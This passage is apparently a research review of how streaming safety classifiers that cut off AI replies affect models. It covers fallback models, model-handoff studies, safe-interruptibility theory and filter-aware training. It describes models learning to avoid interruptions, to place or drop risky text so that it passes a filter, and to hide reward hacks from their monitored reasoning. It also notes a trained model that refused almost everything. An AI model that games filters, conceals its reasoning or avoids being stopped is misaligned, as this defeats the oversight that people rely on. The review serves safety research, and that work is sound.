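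A closer comparison comes from Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Anthropic tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same model without Fable's safeguards. According to Digital Applied (2026), a summary of Anthropic's technical report, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts hit a refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. Another summary, by jc-aiwiki, gives scores of 84.3% for Fable 5, 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8.

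If the safeguards affected only the attempts that changed models, the overall loss of 3.7 points means a loss of about 18 points on those attempts (3.7 ÷ 0.209). That is much more than the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark. Either Mythos 5's advantage is unusually large on the tasks that the classifiers flag, or changing models partway itself hurts performance, and we can't tell which from the scores.

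Stricter safeguards can sharply lower a model's scores on one kind of work and barely affect its scores on others. Mercor, which runs the APEX benchmarks of professional work, retested Fable 5 after Anthropic re-released it with additional safeguards. Its score for finding faults from a system's logs and measurements fell from 69.67% to 50.33%, while its score for connecting software systems fell by only two points. Its score on a separate test of office tasks went from 43.6% to 43.3%. These results are consistent with a classifier flagging more debugging requests, but they don't show how many tasks were switched to another model.

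In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, a refusal typically scores zero if no second model is set up as a fallback. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that this looks the same as a genuine failure. Testers can have Inspect mark the task as an error instead. When fallback is on, Inspect records how many times the second model took over, so testers can report those tasks separately.

In some tasks, a lead agent divides the work among sub-agents, each with its own conversation with the model. Bricken and colleagues explain that when one agent receives a refusal, only that agent moves to the fallback model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a stopped sub-agent continues on Opus while the rest stay on Fable 5.

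This limits the damage but can make the result uneven. A sub-agent that checks a program for security flaws is more likely to trigger the cybersecurity classifier than one that writes the manual, so the weaker model may end up with the security work. The classifiers also check everything a model reads, so a report full of security details could stop the lead agent too when it reads the sub-agent's work.

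Developers also have to turn on fallback for each sub-agent, because the lead agent's setting doesn't carry over. A sub-agent without it returns a refusal, and a program that doesn't check for refusals could treat the empty or partial result as finished work.

### How well one model finishes another's work

Several studies have measured what happens when one model continues from another's text. In all of them, the switch happens at a preset or deliberately chosen point, and none tests a safety stop. They still help estimate how much changing models lowers quality.

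*Reasoning Relay* (2025) comes closest to testing a cut inside a reply. It stopped one model's reasoning on mathematics problems partway and had another model continue it. When Llama-3.1-8B took over from Google's Gemma-3-4B after a quarter of the reasoning, it got 43.6% of the problems right. When it took over after three quarters, it got 63.8%, still below the score without a change of model. These are small, older models, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones.

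A change between turns of a conversation usually has a smaller effect. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every pairing of nine models. One model, A, wrote all the turns except the last, and another, B, wrote the last one. They compared the result with a conversation that B had written throughout:

Δ(A→B) = average score of B after A's turns − average score of B after its own turns

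They ran 200 conversations for each pairing on two tests. One consisted of questions about a passage of text. In the other, every turn added instructions, and the final answer had to satisfy all of them. The change made a statistically significant difference in 16 of 72 pairings on the first test and 18 of 72 on the second, compared with about four expected by chance on each test.

Taking over from another model helped in some cases and hurt in others. GPT-5-nano, a small model, followed all the instructions 13.1 percentage points more often after turns by Claude Sonnet 4.5 than after its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them all 7.6 points less often after turns by GPT-5-nano than after its own. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the second model tends to keep to the format and answers it inherits. On the first test, a model sometimes stayed consistent with an earlier wrong answer instead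 of rereading the passage, which was still available.

A weaker model that takes over as a fallback can therefore benefit from a good beginning by a stronger one. After a cut, the same tendency might lead the second half to the wrong conclusion if the first half is correct but misleading, like the administrator's 660 years.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested this on longer work. They gave agents 500 real software faults to fix and changed models after a set number of steps. They tried seven settings for each starting model. At the earliest, about 5% of its runs on tasks of similar difficulty would already have finished, and at the latest, about half would have. In one version, the second model received the full record of earlier steps. In another, it received only the edited files. The following pass rates are averages over the seven settings and cover only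 tasks that were still unfinished at the switch:

| | Weaker model alone | Stronger, then weaker, with the record | Stronger, then weaker, files only | Stronger model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, then Haiku 4.5 | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then Luna | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% | 85.8% |

The weaker model did much better continuing the stronger model's work than working alone. With the full record of how the stronger model had worked, the Claude pair kept about half of the stronger model's advantage and the GPT pair about four fifths. Both pairs did worse when the weaker model had only the files. This suggests that losing the stronger model's reasoning makes the result worse, which supports passing on as much of the interrupted work as possible.

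The timing of the switch also matters. In *AgentBaton*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had strong models hand programming tasks to the smaller Qwen3.8-27B at different points. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.1% of the tasks alone. The pair solved 56.6% when the switch came 30% of the way through and 67.3% when it came at 60%. Kimi K3, another strong model, solved 73.5% alone. Paired with Qwen, it solved 69.9% with a switch at 30% and 72.6% with a switch at 45%.

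In one task from a second benchmark, the models had to find the peaks in a spectrum, a measurement of scattered light. When Qwen took over at the 30% point, GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at the data but had not worked out what the horizontal axis meant, and Qwen fitted the peaks in the wrong units and failed. When Qwen took over at the 45% point, Sol had worked out and tested the conversion, and Qwen used it to finish the task correctly. Handovers tended to succeed once the first model had produced something that ran, tested it and narrowed down the remaining work. A safety classifier stops a task when the text looks dangerous, which may be well before the first model has done this.

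*AgentBaton* also gives weak evidence that passing on a model's record directly helps less when the model's reasoning is hidden. The researchers gave Qwen the record either directly or as a log file that it could search. In changes at the 30% point on the main programming benchmark, passing the record directly worked better than the log file by 13.3 points for Kimi K3, whose reasoning is visible, but slightly worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose full reasoning is hidden. The researchers suggest that the missing reasoning may be part of the cause, but they compared few models, and the result for Sol was different in some other tests.

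All these figures measure whether the task as a whole succeeds. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) sets a more detailed standard, under which a model that takes over should keep the commitments that still hold, use updated facts and account for operations already completed. By that standard, a fallback model that sent the administrator's staff their reset links but did not unlock their accounts would have failed, even if its text read well.

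Returning to the stronger model doesn't necessarily restore the original quality. Ganz and colleagues also tested having a stronger model take over from a weaker one. With the full record, the Claude pair solved 69.2% of the tasks, compared with 79.2% for the stronger model alone, and the GPT pair solved 67.5%, compared with 83.7%. Leaving out the record helped in this direction, and the GPT pair rose to 79.7% when the stronger model received only the files. A user who switches back to Fable 5 after a long stretch on Opus may get better results by starting a new conversation with the current files than by continuing the old one.

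## What does a model learn when its training punishes being stopped?

A stop ends one reply but leaves the model unchanged, so the same request from another user will probably end the same way. Developers can change the model through joint training, in which the classifier's verdicts help to train the generator. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, gets a score called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. A model trained this way might learn to avoid harmful text, or it might learn only to avoid stops. Which of these it learns depends largely on the reward for a reply that the classifier has cut off.

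### Safely interruptible agents

The theory began with robots that people could switch off. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and brings it in, so the trip earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner gave carrying the higher reward because it was the more important job.

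Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it learns in this way. Even after many of them, it should come to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To define this exactly, they treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. The agent has a policy π, which gives the probability of each action, and an interruption replaces it with another policy, π_INT. The agent's actual behaviour is a mixture of the two:

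θI·π_INT + (1 − θI)·π

I is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the situation. For instance, it is 1 when someone has pressed the button. θ limits the chance that the interruption takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any I and any π_INT, θ can rise to 1 over time while π still approaches the best policy for the uninterrupted task.

Q-learning, a standard method from the 1980s, meets this definition under certain conditions. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. When an action earns reward r and leads to a new situation s′, the method moves the estimate towards

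r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where γ reduces the weight of later rewards and the maximum covers every action a′ available in s′. The estimate therefore assumes that the agent will do the best thing next. If a person forces it to do something else, the forced action doesn't affect the estimate for the step before. A related method called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so a forced stop lowers the value of whatever led up to it. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by making it use the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

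The conditions mostly concern exploration. The agent must keep trying every action in every situation, and if it were always interrupted at the same point, it would never learn what comes after. The proof therefore lets θ rise only gradually, for example as 1 − c′/√n after n visits to a situation, while the share of random exploratory actions falls as c/√n. It also assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from any other. A language model could never try every possible reply, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰⁰⁰ different replies of 400 tokens.

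The guarantee also depends on treating the interruption as separate from the task. If a stop ends the task and the training records a reward of zero, even Q-learning will assign lower values to situations that risk a stop, just as the warehouse robot does.

### How language models learn from a stop

Developers commonly train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. The model writes several replies to the same request, and training makes each one more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the average:

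change in the model ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

R is the reward that reply y to request x actually earned, including the effect of any stop, b is the average reward, and the last term is the direction of change that makes y more likely. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods of this kind could easily be made safely interruptible. Leike, Martic and colleagues wrote in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that policy-gradient methods are not safely interruptible as they stand, though a simple modification sometimes fixes this.

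Leike and colleagues built a small test of this. A simulated robot crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at each step. One square on the direct path has a 50% chance of holding the robot there until step 100, but a button off the path disables this interruption. Suppose the direct path takes 10 steps and the detour to press the button makes it 14. Without the button, the robot scores either 40 or −100, an average of −30. With the button, it scores 36 every time, so an agent that learns from its rewards has a strong reason to press it.

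*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted these tests to text for language models. On the interruption test, apparently safe behaviour came from misunderstanding the environment, so a model that accepts interruptions in a test may not have worked out that it could avoid them. Reinforcement learning didn't correct the failures across the tests in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they found the safe one.

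One remedy Leike and colleagues list is to continue the task in simulation after an interruption. This would be easy when training a language model, since no user is reading. The developer could let each reply run past the point where the classifier would have stopped it and score the whole text, so that the stop had no effect on the reward.

However, a developer may want the model to learn from some stops. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward already describes the task correctly, and their robot does nothing wrong by going out in the rain. A safety classifier stops a reply because the text looks harmful, and it is often right, so the developer would like the model to learn from the justified stops and ignore the false alarms. Safe interruptibility doesn't distinguish between them, so the developer would need another way to tell which stops were justified.

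### Ten sentences, one of them risky

An invented example shows how the scoring of cut replies affects what a model learns. A reply has ten equally useful sentences, each worth 0.1. One of them has a 30% chance of setting off the classifier, which would stop the reply before that sentence appeared. The other nine are never stopped. The average reward depends on where the risky sentence goes and on how the developer scores a cut reply:

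| The risky sentence | A cut reply earns nothing | Delivered sentences earn credit | The full reply is scored despite the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Placed first | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Placed fifth | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Placed last | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

If a cut reply gets no reward, the model does best to leave the sentence out, because the 30% risk of losing the whole reward outweighs a gain of 10%. If the risk were only 5%, including it would be better, with an expected reward of 0.95.

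If delivered sentences earn credit, the model does best to put the risky sentence last. The other nine have reached the reader by then, so a stop takes away none of their credit. This holds however likely the stop is. Even with a 99% risk, putting the sentence last earns 0.901, slightly more than leaving it out. A developer could prevent this by adding a penalty for every stop. In the original example, a penalty above 0.23 makes it better to leave the sentence out again.

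The first column matches an example Orseau and Armstrong use to prove that the highest-earning policy under interruptions is not, in general, safely interruptible. Their agent can earn 1 at each step by passing through a state where someone may interrupt it, or 0.9 by staying away. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, the first route is worth 2 and staying away is worth 1.8. Once the chance of interruption reaches a half, the first route is worth at most 1.75, so the agent earns more by staying away.

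Omitting a risky passage affects coherence differently from postponing it. In the administrator's reply, the risky passage was the one about a stolen password file. A model that had learned to omit such passages would give the figure of 660 years and supply a working script. The reply would look complete, but its conclusion that eight letters are enough would be wrong. A model that had learned to postpone them would finish the script first, so a stop could no longer leave the staff locked out. But the correction to the 660 years would then come at the end, where a stop would be most likely to remove it.

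A small calculation shows how a policy-gradient method would lead a model to leave the sentence out. Suppose the model writes 20 replies, ten with the sentence and ten without. Of the ten with it, seven finish and earn a reward of 1, while three are stopped and earn 0. The ten without it earn 0.9 each. The average reward is 0.80, so the finished replies with the sentence are 0.2 above average, the stopped ones are 0.8 below, and the replies without it are 0.1 above. These differences add up to −1.0 for replies with the sentence and +1.0 for replies without it, so the update favors leaving it out.

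Dropping the three stopped replies from the training data reverses the result, though it might seem fairer. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce its own bias. Here, the average of the remaining 17 replies is 0.94, and the push becomes +0.41 for including the sentence. The push would still favour the sentence if the classifier had stopped nine of the ten replies containing it, because the one reply left would score higher than the replies without it. The model would learn almost as though the classifier did not exist, even if the sentence was harmful.

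### Training a generator to pass a filter

The example treats the risk as fixed, but a model can also learn to write the same content in a way that scores lower. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a generator to pass a filter often moves its output's scores towards the filter's threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, replies that score 0.49 and 0.01 both pass, so a reward for passing gives the model no reason to lower the score further once it is below 0.5. When the more useful answers to a sensitive question also score higher, a reward for helpfulness pushes the score back up towards 0.5.

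Scores near the threshold are the least reliable guide to whether text is harmful, because a small error there is enough to block a harmless reply or let a harmful one through. A generator trained this way could therefore increase both kinds of mistake without any change in the classifier.

Ball and Haupt prove a related result about the generator and filter as one system. Let t be a reply's score, U₀(t) the value of showing a reply with that score, and U₁(t) the value of blocking it. They assume that showing a reply never becomes more valuable as its score rises, and that blocking it never becomes less valuable. They also assume that the threshold τ is set where the two values are equal. The value of the system,

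U(t) = max{U₀(t), U₁(t)}

is then lowest at t = τ. The proof is short. Below the threshold, showing the reply is worth at least U₀(τ). Above it, blocking the reply is worth at least U₁(τ), which is the same amount.

For example, suppose the score t is the true probability of harm, a correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake is worth 0. Showing a reply is then worth 1 − t on average, and blocking it is worth t. If the system picks the better option, its decision is worth 0.9 on average when t is 0.1 or 0.9, but only 0.5 when t is 0.5.

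That last value shows why the theorem can't serve as a complete training goal. A generator that wrote only blatantly harmful replies would do as well by this measure as one that wrote only harmless replies, because nearly all the harmful ones would be blocked. The result also depends on the classifier's scores rising with the real chance of harm. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that if the classifier is confidently wrong about some type of harm, moving away from the threshold could produce more of it.

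Their training method, Boundary Guidance, combines the two aims in one reward:

R(x, y) = u(x, y) + λ·|t(x, y) − τ|

Here u is a helpfulness score from a separate model, and λ sets the weight of the second term. In the main experiments λ is 1 and τ is 0.5. A reply that scores 0.45 gets a bonus of 0.05, while a reply that scores 0.02 or 0.98 gets 0.48.

Ball and Haupt trained four small open models on 7,880 requests, made up of 4,000 attempts to get round safeguards, 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 harmful questions. The scores came from Llama Guard 2, Meta's 8-billion-parameter classifier. They then used GPT-4.1 to evaluate the output of each generator together with its filter, before and after training. A blocked reply counted as completely harmless and completely unhelpful.

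| Generator | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 (not significant) |

Helpfulness scores before training ranged from 2.13 to 2.77, so the changes in the last column are small. The training moved the scores away from the threshold. On attempts to get round the safeguards, the share of replies scoring below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80% to 97% for the smallest model and from 92% to 100% for the largest.

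This kind of training can easily go wrong when the reward changes. Without the helpfulness term, the three larger models still did well, but the smallest began refusing almost everything, and its helpfulness on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. A refusal is clearly harmless, so it earns nearly the full bonus. Helpfulness also fell, by 0.89, when Ball and Haupt trained the 7B model with a weaker classifier of 2 billion parameters.

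Another version rewarded replies to harmful requests for scoring higher, on the theory that blatant text would be easier for the filter to catch. Harmfulness rose in three of the four models, and helpfulness fell in all of them. The generators seemed to refuse less often and wrote more explicit replies, some of which the filter missed.

The main experiments measure how Boundary Guidance affects a generator, but they don't include a generator trained only to pass the filter, so the drift towards the threshold is inferred rather than measured. The filter judged each reply once, after it was finished, and replies were limited to 96 tokens. The administrator's reply would have reached that limit before the classifier stopped it at token 130.

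Applying the method to mid-reply stops would raise two further problems. First, a streaming classifier scores every prefix, so the score of a reply that turns harmful partway through has to rise from low to high. If scores are averaged over several tokens, it will usually pass close to the threshold on the way, however clear the final verdict is. Second, the bonus for very high scores makes sense only if a blocked reply stays hidden. If a service shows text before checking it, the user would see the beginning of a reply that the generator had learned to make more blatant. A streaming version would probably have to reward only low scores and use the highest score reached at any point in the reply.

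### When the penalty reaches the reasoning

A penalty can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which this happened by accident. The penalty was for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. In one training run, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

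Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

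These percentages have different bases, so they are easier to compare as numbers of hacks. Suppose the model carried out 100 hacks at the start of training, and that hacks then rose by 26%, as suspicious features did. At the start, it would have mentioned 89 hacks and left 11 unmentioned. By the end, it would have mentioned 80 of 126 and left 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% drop in vocabulary must then have had other causes, perhaps shorter mentions or fewer passages about hacks that the model considered but did not carry out.

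A similar run supports the view that the penalty caused the change. In that run, which took place after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at roughly the same rate throughout. Dragan and Popa use the incident to explain why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Ball and Haupt also cite a 2025 warning by Baker and colleagues that too much training pressure on a model's reasoning can lead it to obscure what it is doing.

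Google's run did not involve a safety classifier or any interrupted replies, so its figures can't be used to predict the effect of mid-reply stops. But a generator would face similar pressure if a classifier read its reasoning trace and the developer punished it for each stop. The generator could avoid the penalty by leaving the suspicious words out of its trace and giving the same answer. The flag rate would fall, and the operator might conclude that the model had become safer.

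The case for using stops in training is weaker when the classifier reads the reasoning trace than when it reads the visible reply. Removing dangerous instructions from the reply achieves what the developer wanted, because the user no longer receives them. But if training removes a plan from the trace, the model may still carry out the plan. In both cases, the developer needs a separate test of what the model does.

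### Scores for single tokens

A single reward for the whole reply gives the generator little information about what went wrong. If the administrator's fragment received no reward, policy-gradient training would make all 130 tokens less likely, including the correct calculation of the number of passwords. A classifier that scores each token can give more detailed feedback.

Li and colleagues tried this with the Streaming Content Monitor, their classifier trained on token labels. They started from direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Ordinary DPO makes the rejected reply less likely as a whole. In the token-level version, the monitor's score sₜ sets how much each token of the rejected reply counts:

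γ · Σ sₜ · log [ π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) ]

π(yₜ) is the probability that the model being trained gives to token yₜ after the request and the earlier tokens, and π_ref(yₜ) is the probability before training. The constant γ sets the overall strength. Training pushes this sum down for rejected replies, so tokens with high scores lose the most probability.

In the earlier ten-word example, "steal" scored 0.80 and "First" scored 0.05. If that sentence were a rejected reply, "steal" would have 16 times the weight of "First". "Kill" would have even more weight because it scored 0.85, although it referred to closing a program. The generator would therefore learn from the classifier's false alarm.

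Li and colleagues compared the two versions on an uncensored 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with GPT-4.1 scoring the replies from 1 to 10. Averaged over five types of harm, harmlessness was about 5.9 with the token-level version and 4.9 with ordinary DPO. Helpfulness was slightly lower, at 5.4 compared with 5.6. They call this work preliminary. The result suggests that a streaming classifier's scores can be useful for training, but the model was trained on pairs of complete replies and was never penalised for being stopped.

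This method avoids part of the problem in the ten-sentence example because it doesn't punish the nine harmless sentences along with the risky one. It might still teach the model to leave out the risky sentence. That is a good result if the classifier was right about the sentence, but a more detailed score doesn't show whether it was.

### Updating the generator and classifier in turn

In these experiments the classifier, and therefore its weaknesses, stayed the same while the generator learned. A generator trained this way for long enough may come to rely on those weaknesses. The developer can respond by repeatedly retraining the classifier on the generator's new output and then training the generator against the new classifier.

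In *CHILLGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a classifier for harmful requests in Chinese by alternately training the classifier and a generator of examples. They first trained the classifier on 405,007 examples. The generator then wrote four new versions of each example, and they trained a new classifier on the old and new examples together. Using the generator's own ratings of quality, they trained it to prefer well-written requests that the classifier labelled wrongly over requests it labelled correctly. The improved generator then wrote harder examples for the next classifier. They trained each classifier from scratch to keep it from overfitting to examples it had already seen.

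After three rounds, the 8-billion-parameter classifier reached an F1 score of 89.77 on the developers' own test set. The next best classifier, Qwen3Guard, scored about 77. Part of this lead probably comes from the large Chinese training set, which the developers built around China's rules and categories.

Unlike a chatbot, the generator in this scheme is used to find the classifier's mistakes, and no user reads what it writes. The developers know whether each original request was meant to be harmful, so they can tell when the classifier is wrong. A generator that answers users and earns a reward for avoiding stops would have a similar incentive to exploit those mistakes, since a harmful reply that gets past the classifier earns as much as a harmless one. But developers couldn't identify the mistake from the reward alone.

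Li and colleagues suggest a more direct cycle for chatbots, in which the classifier helps make the generator safer while continuing to guard its output. They tested only the first step, the token-level training. A full cycle would need a person or another system to judge the replies independently, because a classifier trained only on its own labels could repeat its errors each round.

The theory also gets harder when more than one system is learning. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that the guarantee for a single agent doesn't carry over, because each agent's surroundings change as the others learn. In one example, two self-driving cars are on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind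 because he fears a collision. Bob's car gets more reward for going faster, so it learns to follow so closely that Adam is afraid to brake, even though he still can.

El Mhamdi and colleagues recover a form of the guarantee when every agent can see what all the others do and updates its estimates in a way that doesn't depend on the interruptions. It can still hold when agents see only their own actions, if they can detect interruptions and leave the affected experience out of their learning. This is consistent with the ten-sentence calculation, where dropping stopped replies caused a bias. Their method works on the individual steps of Q-learning, while the calculation removed whole replies from a policy-gradient method, and which replies it removed depended on their content.

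The cars are only loosely comparable to a generator and its classifier, but a similar effect could occur wherever an operator adjusts the classifier in response to the damage that stops cause. If a coding model's half-finished scripts tend to lock people out of their accounts, the operator has a reason to raise the threshold for stopping it. A generator trained to avoid stops would then gain from writing work that is dangerous to interrupt. None of these experiments has shown a language model learning to do this, and a developer could reduce the incentive by setting the threshold without considering the consequences of cutting a reply off.

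## Can a model be trained to cope with being cut off?

Developers can also train a model to give a good answer when it is cut off. Nearly all the research on this concerns length limits, where the software ends a reasoning trace after a set number of tokens and prompts the model for an answer. Models without such training often continue their reasoning in the answer or stop too soon.

### Results that are usable at any time

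Computer scientists call a method "anytime" if it can stop at any moment and still give a usable result, which should improve the longer it runs. A route planner that quickly finds some route and then looks for shorter ones is an anytime method, unlike one that builds a single route road by road and has no complete route until it finishes.

The idea dates from the 1980s. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization*, made it a training goal for language models, with a method called AnytimeReasoner. Ordinary training rewards the answer that follows the full trace. AnytimeReasoner averages the reward over several possible cuts:

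J = E[ P₁·r(z₁) + P₂·r(z₂) + … + Pₘ·r(zₘ) ]

Here zⱼ is the trace cut at the jth length limit, r(zⱼ) is the chance that an answer based on it is correct, and Pⱼ is the probability of drawing that limit. E is the average over questions and traces. With four equally likely limits, a trace that supports the right answer from the first limit onwards scores 1 and one that supports it only at the last scores 0.25, whereas ordinary training would reward both equally.

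### AnytimeReasoner step by step

The main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and about 40,000 mathematics problems:

1. The model writes eight reasoning traces for a problem, each up to 8,000 tokens long.
2. The software cuts each trace at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. It can weight the four results by their probabilities, so it doesn't have to pick one limit at random.
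3. After each cut it adds the end-of-reasoning marker and the words "Final Answer", and the model writes four answers of up to 128 tokens. The share that are correct is the reward for that limit.
4. Training adjusts the answering and the reasoning separately, although one model does both.

Training for the answering step compares the four answers written from the same cut trace, so the model learns to answer as well as it can from whatever reasoning it has. Training the reasoning step requires identifying which part of the trace to credit.

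The earlier trace about Allen's age shows how this works. Suppose the limits were 256, 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens, all equally likely. The answers at those points were 112, 109, 109 and 109, so the rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1. For each token, the method adds up the weighted rewards still to come and subtracts a prediction, which is an average of the earlier rewards scaled to the limits that remain. In this example, each step back in the trace halves a reward's weight.

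| Tokens | Reward still to come | Predicted from earlier cuts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 257–512 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 513–768 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 769–1,024 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |

Most of the credit goes to the passage where the answer became right. The first 256 tokens have no earlier cut to compare with, so the method compares them with other traces for the same problem over the same limits. It blends both comparisons for later tokens, giving more weight to the trace's own earlier cuts as the trace gets longer.

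Qi and colleagues compared the result with GRPO, the standard method, which compares whole replies to the same problem. These are average scores on five mathematics tests:

| | Average over cuts every 250 tokens | With 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.8% | 45.6% |
| GRPO | 43.0% | 50.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, reasoning rewarded only at 8,000 tokens | 44.9% | 52.7% |
| AnytimeReasoner, four limits equally likely | 46.0% | 52.5% |

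AnytimeReasoner beat GRPO by 3 points on average across the cuts. Training the answers separately and assigning credit in a new way accounted for 1.9 of those points. Varying the limit on the reasoning step added the other 1.1 but made no real difference at full length.

### Separate allowances for thinking and answering

A model with a single limit of 2,000 tokens may use all of them for reasoning and never answer. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides the limit into t tokens for reasoning and s for the answer. If the model is still reasoning after t tokens, the software inserts the end-of-reasoning marker, and the model has s tokens left for its answer.

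Dividing the token limit between reasoning and answer helps even without training, but cutting the reasoning short still lowers accuracy, especially in programming. The researchers therefore trained models under the same rule, with about 1,000 tokens for each part and a reward for a correct answer. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model took only 200 steps. The limit stayed fixed during training, but the model also improved at other limits.

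Without any limit, the trained mathematics model used 32% fewer tokens on the 2024 AIME, but its accuracy fell from 41% to 35%. A 14-billion-parameter programming model used 37% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, and its score rose slightly, from 58.1% to 58.4%.

### Matching the limit to the problem

Both methods use the same limits for easy and hard problems. Rahman, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking*, adjust the limits during training, in what they call a budget curriculum. They sort the problems into four groups by difficulty and track ρ, the share of each group that the model currently solves. The average limit for a group is then

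starting limit × (1 − 0.6ρ) + 0.3 × (1 − ρ) × 4,096

With a starting limit of 1,000 tokens, a group that the model solves 90% of the time gets 583 tokens on average, and one it solves 10% of the time gets 2,046. Training also picks problems in proportion to ρ(1 − ρ), which favours those the model solves about half the time.

The full method also tells the model the limit in advance, gives it a bonus when further reasoning turns a wrong answer right, and gives it a penalty when further reasoning turns a right answer wrong. With 512 tokens on MATH, a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 52.7%, compared with 48.6% for AnytimeReasoner and 44.2% for GRPO. With 4,096 tokens, the scores were 71.8%, 70.1% and 68.7%.

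The curriculum itself contributed little. Adding it to the version that knew its limit raised accuracy at 1,024 tokens from 59.8% to 60.4%. At that limit, the method scored twice as high as AnytimeReasoner on the AIME, but it did so by solving four problems out of 24 instead of two. Rahman and colleagues also write that their 61.5% at 1,024 tokens surpasses GRPO's 62.4% at 2,048, although it is lower, so readers should treat their comparisons with some caution.

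### Do the useful steps move earlier?

A model could cope better with cuts by reaching the important steps sooner or by answering better from the same unfinished reasoning. Xu and colleagues separated the two by having one model write the reasoning and another the answer. The scores are for the 2024 AIME, with about 1,000 tokens for the answer:

| Reasoning by | Answer by | 500 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
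|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 2.1% | 4.8% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| Trained model | Original model | 3.5% | 7.9% | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| Original model | Trained model | 10.8% | 14.2% | 21.9% | 26.4% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 13.5% | 17.5% | 24.8% | 27.9% |

The second row shows that the trained model's unfinished reasoning was more useful, even to a model without the training. The gain was 8.1 points at 2,000 tokens but only 1.4 at 500. Better answering helped more than better reasoning at every limit. Some of that help may have come from extra reasoning in the answer, since 1,000 tokens leave plenty of room for it and the trained model's answers got slightly longer as its thinking limit shrank.

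In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence that training compresses the reasoning. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, at which the untrained model almost always ran out of room on AIME problems. Forcing that model to answer raised its accuracy by 8.9 points, whereas training raised it by 34.8, so most of the improvement must have come from better use of the first 4,000 tokens. Neither team located the decisive step in each trace before and after training, so the evidence that this step moved is indirect.

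### When running out of room counts as failure

Long replies take a lot of compute to generate, so developers normally set a maximum length during reinforcement learning. Many give no reward, or a penalty, to a reply that reaches the limit without an answer. Some of these replies contain sound reasoning that needed a few hundred more tokens to reach an answer, and training makes that reasoning less likely too.

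*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced leaving replies that were cut off out of the training update. This raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. The researchers later added a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to its maximum at 20,480, which raised the score from 38% to 41%.

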